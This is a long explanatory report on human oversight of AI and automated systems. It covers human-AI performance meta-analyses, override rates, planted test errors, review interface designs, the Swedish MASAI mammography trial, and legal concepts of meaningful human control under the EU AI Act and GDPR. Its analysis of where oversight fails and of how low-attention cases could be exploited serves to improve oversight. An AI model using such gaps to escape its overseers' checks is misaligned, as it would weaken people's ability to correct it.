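The first measure compares the belief a rational operator would form from all the evidence with the beliefs they would form from the machine alone and from their own observations alone. In the earlier target-finding example, the machine's flag alone gave a 69% chance of a target, the operator's impression alone gave 50%, and both together gave 90%. The final belief is closer to the one based on the machine alone, so the operator contributed less than half of the information.

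The second measure compares the operator's choice with the best choice available given what the operator knew. Douer and Meyer use the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. If nearly all such warnings are false and each takes a lot of work to investigate, ignoring one may have been reasonable even though the result was terrible.

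This second score runs from 0 to 1, but it depends on the unit used for the costs. A choice that is one unit worse than the best one scores 0.37. If the same loss is expressed in a unit a thousand times smaller, the score is practically zero. The measure is more useful for ranking an operator's options than for judging how reasonable they were.

### Whether people and AI do better together

None of these measures shows whether an operator's influence improves the results on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

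The analysis expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second difference varied a great deal with the task and with whether people or AI were better at it.

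| Results included | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 of the 370 results. The contrast in the last two rows is much more reliable. It is also a problem for human oversight of very accurate machines, because people tend to make the results worse when the machine is better at the task than they are.

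The comparison is slightly unfair to combinations, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck and so overstates how good that performer is. This could explain part of a difference of 0.23, but could hardly explain one of 0.54. A more important limitation is that the experiments measured average performance on ordinary tasks, so they provide little evidence about an operator whose job is to notice a rare case that the designers did not foresee.

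In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues suspect that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-analysed the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback.

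When participants received both feedback and an explanation of the AI's advice, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30, though this could be chance. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. This may be because people need to see some outcomes before they can tell which explanations to believe. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Feedback is also not always enough, since the weak inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiment learned the right answer after every item and still did worse than their machine.

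Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. It collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

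The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI by itself. Without that test, an experiment can show that AI helps people but can't show whether adding a person improves on the AI alone, which is the comparison that matters when an operator's task is to correct the machine. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand.

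Human-AI combinations did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The first analysis had only three such experiments, too few to draw a conclusion. The association found more recently is still exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have used more suitable tasks.

### When a person adds accuracy

A person can improve on a good machine if they have different information. If their observations are independent of the machine's, the best sensitivity that the two can reach together is

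d′(together) = √(d′(person)² + d′(machine)²).

The target-finding machine from the earlier example had a sensitivity of 2.56, and the operator who judged 80% of each kind of object correctly had 1.68. Together they could reach 3.06. The gain from adding a person shrinks quickly as the machine's advantage grows. A person with half the machine's sensitivity can improve on the machine alone by at most 12%, and a person with a third of it by about 5%. Even these gains require the machine to report its score for each object, because a yes-or-no answer discards some of the information in the score.

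The gain also depends on how much the person's errors differ from the machine's. If the two are equally sensitive, combining them multiplies the sensitivity by √(2/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the errors in their observations. The gain is 41% if the errors are uncorrelated, 15% if the correlation is 0.5, and zero if both always misread the same cases in the same way. Radiologists who read the same X-ray as the AI share some of its errors, so they add less than the first formula gives.

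Finally, the person has to know when to defer. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used the same interface, with an AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the errors were independent, the person, the AI or both would be right in about 95% of the bird cases and 88% of the review cases. A person who always knew when to defer to the AI would reach those figures. People working with the AI came close on the birds but did worse than the AI alone on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who cannot recognise a fake review has little basis for judging whether the AI is right about one.

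### Override rates

Organisations rarely have the data for an experiment, but many can easily count how often operators overrule the machine. This override rate is hard to interpret. When there are only two options, each correct override removes a mistake and each incorrect one adds a mistake. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the operator improves the results only if more than half of their overrides are correct.

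Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the inspection task with 30 students while 30 others watched. The researchers set the machines' error rates, so the effect of the overrides can be calculated from their results. The table gives approximate numbers per 1,000 items.

| | Poor machine | Good machine |
|---|---|---|
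| Mistakes by the machine alone | 310 | 130 |
| Overrides | 289 | 150 |
| Correct overrides | 143 | 45 |
| Incorrect overrides | 146 | 104 |
| Mistakes by the two together | 314 | 189 |

Participants overrode the good machine 15% of the time and increased the number of mistakes by almost half, so an override rate of that size is not by itself a sign of healthy independence. They told the machine's right answers from its wrong ones about equally well in both conditions (a d′ of 0.7 with the poor machine and 0.8 with the good one). Their overrides did more harm with the good machine because it had fewer mistakes to find. An ideal inspector with the same eyesight would have overridden it about 16 times in 1,000 and reduced its mistakes only from 130 to about 127.

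A low override rate is just as ambiguous. The best operator at the dairy almost never overrides the alert, but an officer who approves every target without reading it never overrides the system either. A falling rate can mean that the machine has improved or that the operators have stopped checking.

Comparing the override rates for right and wrong recommendations is more informative than the overall rate. A study of the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County made this comparison, but it requires knowing afterwards which recommendations were right. Often that information exists only if the human accepts the recommendation, or only if the human rejects it. For example, if an officer refuses a target, nobody attacks it, and nobody may ever find out whether it was military.

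### Planted errors

An organisation can avoid this problem by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the operators catch. It also has to count how many correct recommendations they reject, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The organisation can use the two rates to calculate an operator's sensitivity to the machine's mistakes, separately from their general willingness to overrule it. It can also use the planted cases to train operators.

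The estimate is rough unless there are many planted cases. If an operator catches 14 out of 20, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. Planting more cases makes the estimate more precise but the job less realistic. Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the organisation plants another 20 errors in every 1,000. Errors are then 21 times as common, and operators who notice this will look harder than they would in ordinary work. In a live system, someone also has to withdraw each planted case before anyone acts on it.

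The result depends on which errors the testers choose. The workers who checked greenhouse-gas figures caught most simple slips but missed most errors that took accounting knowledge to spot, so a test with only wrong digits would have overstated how well they catch errors.

Planted errors can also reveal that operators lack the evidence they need. Suppose testers add to a target list a building that became a school after the photograph in its file was taken. If reviewers who reliably catch wrong coordinates all approve the building, the problem is probably the file rather than their attention. But testers can find such a gap this way only if they think of that kind of error first.

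## Designs that help operators judge for themselves

Planted errors can show that operators approve too many of the machine's answers, but the remedy depends on the cause. Operators who accept answers without thinking need a reason to stop and think, those who have only an old photograph need a new one, and those with 15 seconds per case need more time.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A machine's suggestion can act as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust too little. To prevent this, a system can withhold its suggestion until the operator has recorded a judgement. The operator then sees the suggestion and keeps or changes that judgement. The organisation can also use the recorded judgements to see what its operators would have decided alone.

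An early test was *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals online. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. In some rounds, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

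| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The delays more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have raised it by almost five points, so worse answers on the meals where the AI was right must have lowered it by about five. Participants followed wrong suggestions in 48% of cases instead of 64%, which is a larger drop. The delays therefore seem to have made people somewhat more selective, as well as more sceptical.

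Participants rated the designs with delays as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so an organisation that asks its users which interface they prefer may choose the wrong one. The designs mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work.

When the AI is very good, it may matter less whether operators see its advice before or after making their own assessment. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who wrote down their own assessment first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% afterwards. The three-point gap could be chance, but doctors who used the AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored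 about as well as either group, so the doctors had little bad advice to resist.

In the experiment, the researchers had also told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may therefore only be seeing their own answer repeated. A safer system would show the AI the doctor's answer only after it had analysed the case.

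Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which an AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after controlling for whether the AI and the participant were right. The analysis covered only 27 people.

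Patients may prefer a doctor who forms an independent view before looking at an AI's output. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that, in invented consultations, people's aversion to AI help with diagnosis disappeared when the doctor did this.

### Questions that make people reflect

A system can also show its answer and then ask the operator to question it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if an important step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

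The paper recommends the question about assumptions as the best way to reduce overreliance. People who answered it accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than the group that had no questions. In the paper's fuller statistical model, the question is linked to less accurate feedback than no question. That may be a mistake in the analysis, because the same model also reverses the raw results on which tasks were harder. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for adding such questions.

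Participants rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, although the combination did not significantly reduce their errors. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a more successful experiment by Li and colleagues, in which guided reflection on an AI's explanations reduced overreliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations are meant for operators who cannot tell how a machine reached its conclusion, but the participants who found the right ingredient only 8% of the time were shown an explanation. The simulated AI erred by overlooking an ingredient. It might miss the rice, for example, and suggest a substitute for the carrots. The explanation then gave the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour, which could both be correct for carrots. The screen also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could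 have noticed that the rice was missing by comparing the list with the photograph.

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than solving the problem again. Suppose a program classifies 8,051 as not prime. If it also shows that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check the result with one multiplication. An explanation that the number resembles others that are not prime would not make the result easier to check, but the user may trust it more. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased overreliance because people took them as a sign of competence. The EDPS lists the belief that explainable AI improves human oversight among its "flawed assumptions".

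A mark on a mammogram is easy to check because it shows the radiologist where to look, but it doesn't help with a cancer the software has missed.

A machine can also state how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 70% of cases where it reports 70% confidence. Buçinca and colleagues added a message about the AI's confidence to some of the explanations, but the message made no significant difference. By contrast, *First Impressions* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model. Both results are plausible, because knowing when to doubt a machine improves a decision only if the person has a better answer.

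### Access to independent evidence

Prompts and explanations can't help an operator whose only evidence is wrong. The simplest remedy is to link each label to the original data, so that clicking on it opens the image behind it, with its date and source. A planner who clicked on "naval base" in Minab and saw a seven-year-old photograph would have had a reason to ask for a newer one. Operators in a hurry may not click, so a system could also display the date beside the label.

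If the original data may be wrong, the operator needs a second source. With two sensors, a computer can compare the readings and alert the operator when they differ by more than a set amount. In both 737 MAX crashes, a comparison would have shown that a sensor had failed, but not which one. With three sensors, the computer can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

A majority can still be wrong if one cause affects several sensors. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 10,000 flights. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 100 million flights. But if ice blocks both once in 100,000 flights, joint failures are about 1,000 times as common. Air France 447 had several pitot probes, but all were exposed to the same ice crystals. A different kind of instrument is therefore more useful than another copy of the same one.

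### Planted test cases

Organisations can use planted errors to keep operators alert as well as to measure their performance. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the software identifies it as a test, and the screener checks the bag again without the added picture. If the screener clears the bag, the software shows them what they missed.

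The tests address the problem that people overlook rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much the tests could help. The observer in the earlier vigilance example caught only 8% of targets when one item in 1,000 was a target. If tests raise the rate to about one in 20 and the observer adjusts to it, the observer will catch about 55% with the same eyesight, but will also give seven or eight false alarms per 1,000 harmless bags, up from almost none.

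Testing bag screeners with inserted pictures of threats works only if real threats look like the pictures. If the pictures have unnaturally sharp edges, screeners may learn to look for sharp edges. The tests also take time, since a screener who handles 1,000 bags has to stop for 50 of them.

### Driver cameras and workload limits

In a car with partial automation, a driver-monitoring camera uses infrared light to track the driver's head and eyes, even at night. If the driver looks away from the road for more than a few seconds, the car gives a warning, then a stronger one. Some cars slow down and stop if the driver still does not respond.

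In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, a driver who was reading needed 6.2 seconds of warning. A driver who is watching the road and already knows the lorry is not moving needs only 3.7, because they don't need the 2.5 seconds for looking up and understanding. But a camera can only confirm where the driver's eyes are pointing, so a driver who is looking ahead while thinking about work may pass the camera's check.

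False warnings can annoy drivers, who may then ignore the system or cover its camera. Suppose the software assesses the driver every ten seconds and the driver is inattentive 2% of the time. If it detects 90% of the inattentive periods and wrongly flags 1% of the attentive ones, it gives about ten warnings an hour, of which three or four are false.

In control rooms and offices, managers can limit the number of cases per hour, schedule breaks or set a minimum time for each case. A limit protects the quality of review only if the machine pauses when reviewers reach the limit. Otherwise a queue builds up, and the organisation has to decide which cases need less attention.

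### Dividing mammograms between one reader and two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although they find cancer in only about five women in 1,000. The Swedish trial MASAI, which enrolled more than 100,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, tested whether an AI could direct the second reading to the women who needed it most. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

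1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores from 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of the total.
3. The radiologists know the score from the start, but they read the images before turning on the AI's marks. Only examinations with scores of 8 or more have marks.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The trial told them to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

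In the comparison group, two readers examined each mammogram without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers diagnosed between screenings.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
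|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. That is much better than most laboratory experiments on human-AI combinations would suggest.

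Cancers diagnosed between screenings are an important test, because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. AI screening had 12% fewer of these diagnoses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but did not establish a reduction. ecancer's (2026) press text, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, overstates this result by claiming that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%.

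The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings, so most of the additional cancers would probably have been found later, or never. Reassuringly, the AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

The radiologists' judgement mattered. In the first 80,000 women, the AI placed 490 examinations in its highest-risk group. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have meant up to 301 more false alarms, though some of the women who were not recalled may also have had cancer.

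The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the scores, the marks or the second readings made the difference. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk examinations and slower in low-risk ones. This is sound in signal detection terms, but it makes the low-risk work very monotonous. Radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. A radiologist who read 5,000 of these a year would find about one cancer, and might stop looking carefully.

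Replacing one of two human readers with an AI has had mixed results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced one of two radiologists with an AI and found about 4% more cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI replaced the first reader. Second readers were better at overturning the AI's wrong opinions than those of a human first reader, but the AI raised so many false alarms that final accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.0% for two humans.

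### Where the Swedish result may not transfer

Radiologists in breast screening can learn whether a woman they recalled had cancer, because she has further tests. Officers who approve strikes often get no such feedback. With AI, the increase in cancer detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women screened and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that feedback helped the radiologists learn to work with the AI, but the rise from 20% to 29% could also be chance.

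A smuggler or an enemy commander who learns that low-scoring cases get less attention will try to make their own case look like one. The rate of one cancer in 5,000 low-risk examinations held because nobody in cancer screening was trying to change it. Sending a random share of low-scoring cases to a second reader would make the system harder to exploit, though it would then save less time.

The trial also used one AI and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, an option that an air-defence crew with one minute to decide does not have.

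### Approving every action or only the doubtful ones

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination. Some systems go further, referring only doubtful cases to a person and handling the rest alone. This gives people more time for each case they see, but the system has to identify the cases it may get wrong.

Let s be the share of the machine's errors that are among the cases it refers. Selective referral catches more errors than reviewing everything if

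s × (share caught in referred cases) > (share caught when reviewing everything).

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which are wrong, and people have 1,000 minutes to review them. If they spend one minute on each and catch half the errors, they catch 25. They could instead spend ten minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful actions and catch 90% of the errors among them.

| Share of errors among the 100 referred actions | Errors caught |
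|---|---|
| 10%, as with random selection | 4 or 5 |
| 56% | 25 |
| 80% | 36 |

With these numbers, selective referral is better only if the machine refers more than about 56% of its own errors. It may do so when errors come from blurred images or borderline scores, which it can detect. It cannot do so when the error lies in data that show no sign of being wrong. A program whose data list the school in Minab only as a naval base could report high confidence and not refer the case to anyone. The EDPS also lists as flawed the assumption that systems will hand control to a person in atypical situations.

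An organisation can test the machine's confidence by having people review a random sample of the cases it did not refer. If they check 200 and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 errors in 10,000 actions. This may be acceptable for sorting email but not for missile strikes, so the rule for referral should also depend on how much harm an error would do. An action with very serious and irreversible consequences may need human approval even when the machine's confidence is very high.

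### What overseers asked for

In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, 12 psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking and also designed, on paper, the interface they would have liked. One participant said the familiar layout of the answers had drawn them back into their old exam-marking habits.

The participants wanted to know what their job was, where the AI was likely to be wrong, and whether their work made a difference. They also wanted contact with others doing the same job. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and three added confidence scores so that they could focus on the answers that most needed checking. Other ideas included reminders to take breaks, a fixed end to each session, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Two groups wanted a human-like or animal character to represent the AI, but Faas and colleagues warn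 that such a character may increase bias.

Overseers' motivation can also affect which errors they find. One participant enjoyed the work more after deciding to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, reasoning that undeserved points do not hurt a student. An overseer who works this way may find the job more meaningful, but will leave most overly generous marks uncorrected.

Two groups removed the button for accepting each mark, so that people would not feel obliged to check every answer. That suits a job where nobody can check everything, but it changes the arrangement from human in the loop to human on the loop, because each mark stands unless someone changes it. The record also no longer shows whether the overseer checked an answer and agreed with its mark or never opened it. Faas and colleagues did not test whether the paper designs helped people catch more errors.

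## What law and policy require of human control

Many organisations keep a person in the loop because a rule requires it, but the rules differ in what that person must be able to do. Much of the debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners introduced in discussions of autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that simply requiring an operator somewhere in the chain is too loose, because operators often have too little time and an incomplete picture of the situation.

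### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their definition on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a potent drug may fail the test, because even a strong reason to stop would not stop them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the "process" to include machines and everyone who designs or uses them. They set two conditions:

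- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, such as whether children are near a target.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts were different, so a good record does not prove it. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

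Suppose an officer approves every target on a list without knowing how the software chose them or how old its data are. One test of tracking is whether the strike would still go ahead if a building on the list had become a school. If no one would notice the change, tracking fails, even if every building on the list is in fact military. If the software checks recent photographs and removes schools by itself, tracking may succeed without the officer contributing anything.

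The officer does not meet the tracing condition either, but the commander who introduced the software might, by knowing its weaknesses and accepting responsibility for its use. On this definition, a system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when the person who approves its output has no real authority.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, so nobody meets the tracing condition. Naming a responsible person would not solve this. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the person also needs suitable training and a system that lets them act on their responsibility.

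A system can be under human control in this sense and still act wrongly. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war because it offers a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter view, in which a system must respond to reasons that justify an action, not just those that motivate the person in charge. This view fits ordinary ideas of good conduct better, but makes it harder to say that the commander was in control of a crime.

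Kozlovski raises the different problem that the reasons may not favour a single answer. One job applicant may have more experience and another better ideas, with neither better overall. If a decision aid presents one of them as the best, it has chosen between them on some other basis, and the operator may not realise there was still a choice to make.

An inspector could test tracking by changing one fact in a test case and checking whether the final decision changes. To test tracing, the inspector could ask the people who are supposed to be responsible what the system gets wrong and what they would have to answer for.

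### Control through knowledge and prediction

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides control into awareness, weaponeering (choosing a suitable weapon), context control, predictability and accountability. It starts with awareness, or what the operator and the commander know. Knowing the weapon and the surroundings helps a commander choose the right weapon and limit where and when it operates. This knowledge and these limits let the commander predict what the weapon will do, and a commander who could predict the result can fairly be held accountable for it.

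An operator can lack awareness because they do not understand the system, trust it too much or know too little about the target area. An officer who approves without understanding therefore fails at the first step, on which the later steps depend. The verdict on the officer is clearer under this account than under tracing, because here a well-informed designer cannot make up for an ignorant user.

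Predictability alone does not prevent mistakes. If a weapon picks the wrong target in 2% of attacks, a commander can predict about two mistakes in 100 attacks without being able to prevent them. Restricting the context in which a weapon is used can reduce the harm. For example, a weapon that cannot tell fishing boats from warships is less dangerous in waters without fishing boats.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey sets stricter conditions. The person must be aware of the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, take an active part in the decision, have time to deliberate and be able to call off the attack quickly. He rejects systems that choose a target for a person to approve, and systems that give the person only a short time to veto an attack. He accepts a list of suggested targets only if the operator has time to assess each one.

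Sharkey cites the Patriot shootdowns as an example of the effects of a short veto time. The Tornado case only partly supports him, because the Patriot crew used the time they had to check the system's label, but the same fault affected both the label and the check.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain products, covered by Annex I of the Act, and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and border control, covered by Annex III. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to do five things, and an inspector could check each of them:

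| What overseers must be able to do | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Ask overseers where it fails, and compare their answers with test results |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Plant wrong outputs among correct ones and count how many they accept |
| Interpret the output correctly | Show them sample outputs and ask what each one means |
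| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Find past overrides and see whether the organisation acted on them |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Press the stop button |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop may be enough if the risks are low. The stop button is easy to test, but awareness of automation bias is much harder to test. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 may be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness requirement as a duty to notify. An inspector who only looked for a warning in the manual would then find one, even if it had no effect on the overseers.

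Laux and Ruschemeier prefer to interpret the duty as requiring measures that reduce the bias. Proving that bias occurred would still be difficult, because the correct result is unknown for many decisions. An inspector can avoid this problem by testing overseers with planted errors, provided that the test also counts the correct outputs they reject.

The duty to enable awareness of the bias also falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But much of the bias comes from workload and other conditions controlled by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them.

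IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often assume an organisational chart proves oversight. An inspector could instead ask for training records and workload figures, and interview overseers who have disagreed with the system. The EDPS points out that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with such requirements.

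A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector can check the log for two confirmations, but the second check catches far fewer errors if both people make the same mistakes.

If two people each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of them. If half of each person's errors come from resemblances that would fool anyone, both will confirm about 11%. Two people who compare the same blurred photographs are likely to share many errors, so an inspector should also find out whether they had other evidence.

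The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 14's general duties still apply, but do not require a second person.

Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk under the Act. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of software that ranks job applications, which remains high-risk even if a manager approves the final hire.

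None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The duties for AI in products covered by Annex I start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Until the relevant date, an inspector can look at how companies are preparing but cannot enforce Article 14 against them.

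### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

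Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee sign each batch of results. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Staff had taken part, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

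The EU's Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

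This comes closer than Article 14 to addressing real authority, because it covers the score's effect on the decision as well as who signed the refusal. But neither frequent agreement nor a low causal share proves that a loan officer deferred to the score. An inspector would also need to know how long the officer spent on each file, what the file contained besides the score, and whether the officer had ever changed a result. A one-second review proves that nobody weighed the evidence, but an officer could also spend ten minutes on a file without weighing it.

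When operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to be cautious and oversee the system as if it made the decisions on its own. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the GDPR, but it avoids the need to prove what each operator was thinking.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The United States has told other governments that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so the phrase does not require a person to approve each attack.

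Human judgement can come before an attack. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) gives the example of Aegis, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes*. A commander can set Aegis to respond automatically to one kind of threat and to require approval for another. If the commander has understood the situation, the system carries out their judgement faster than a crew could. But settings chosen hours earlier may be wrong if an airliner appears where the commander expected only missiles.

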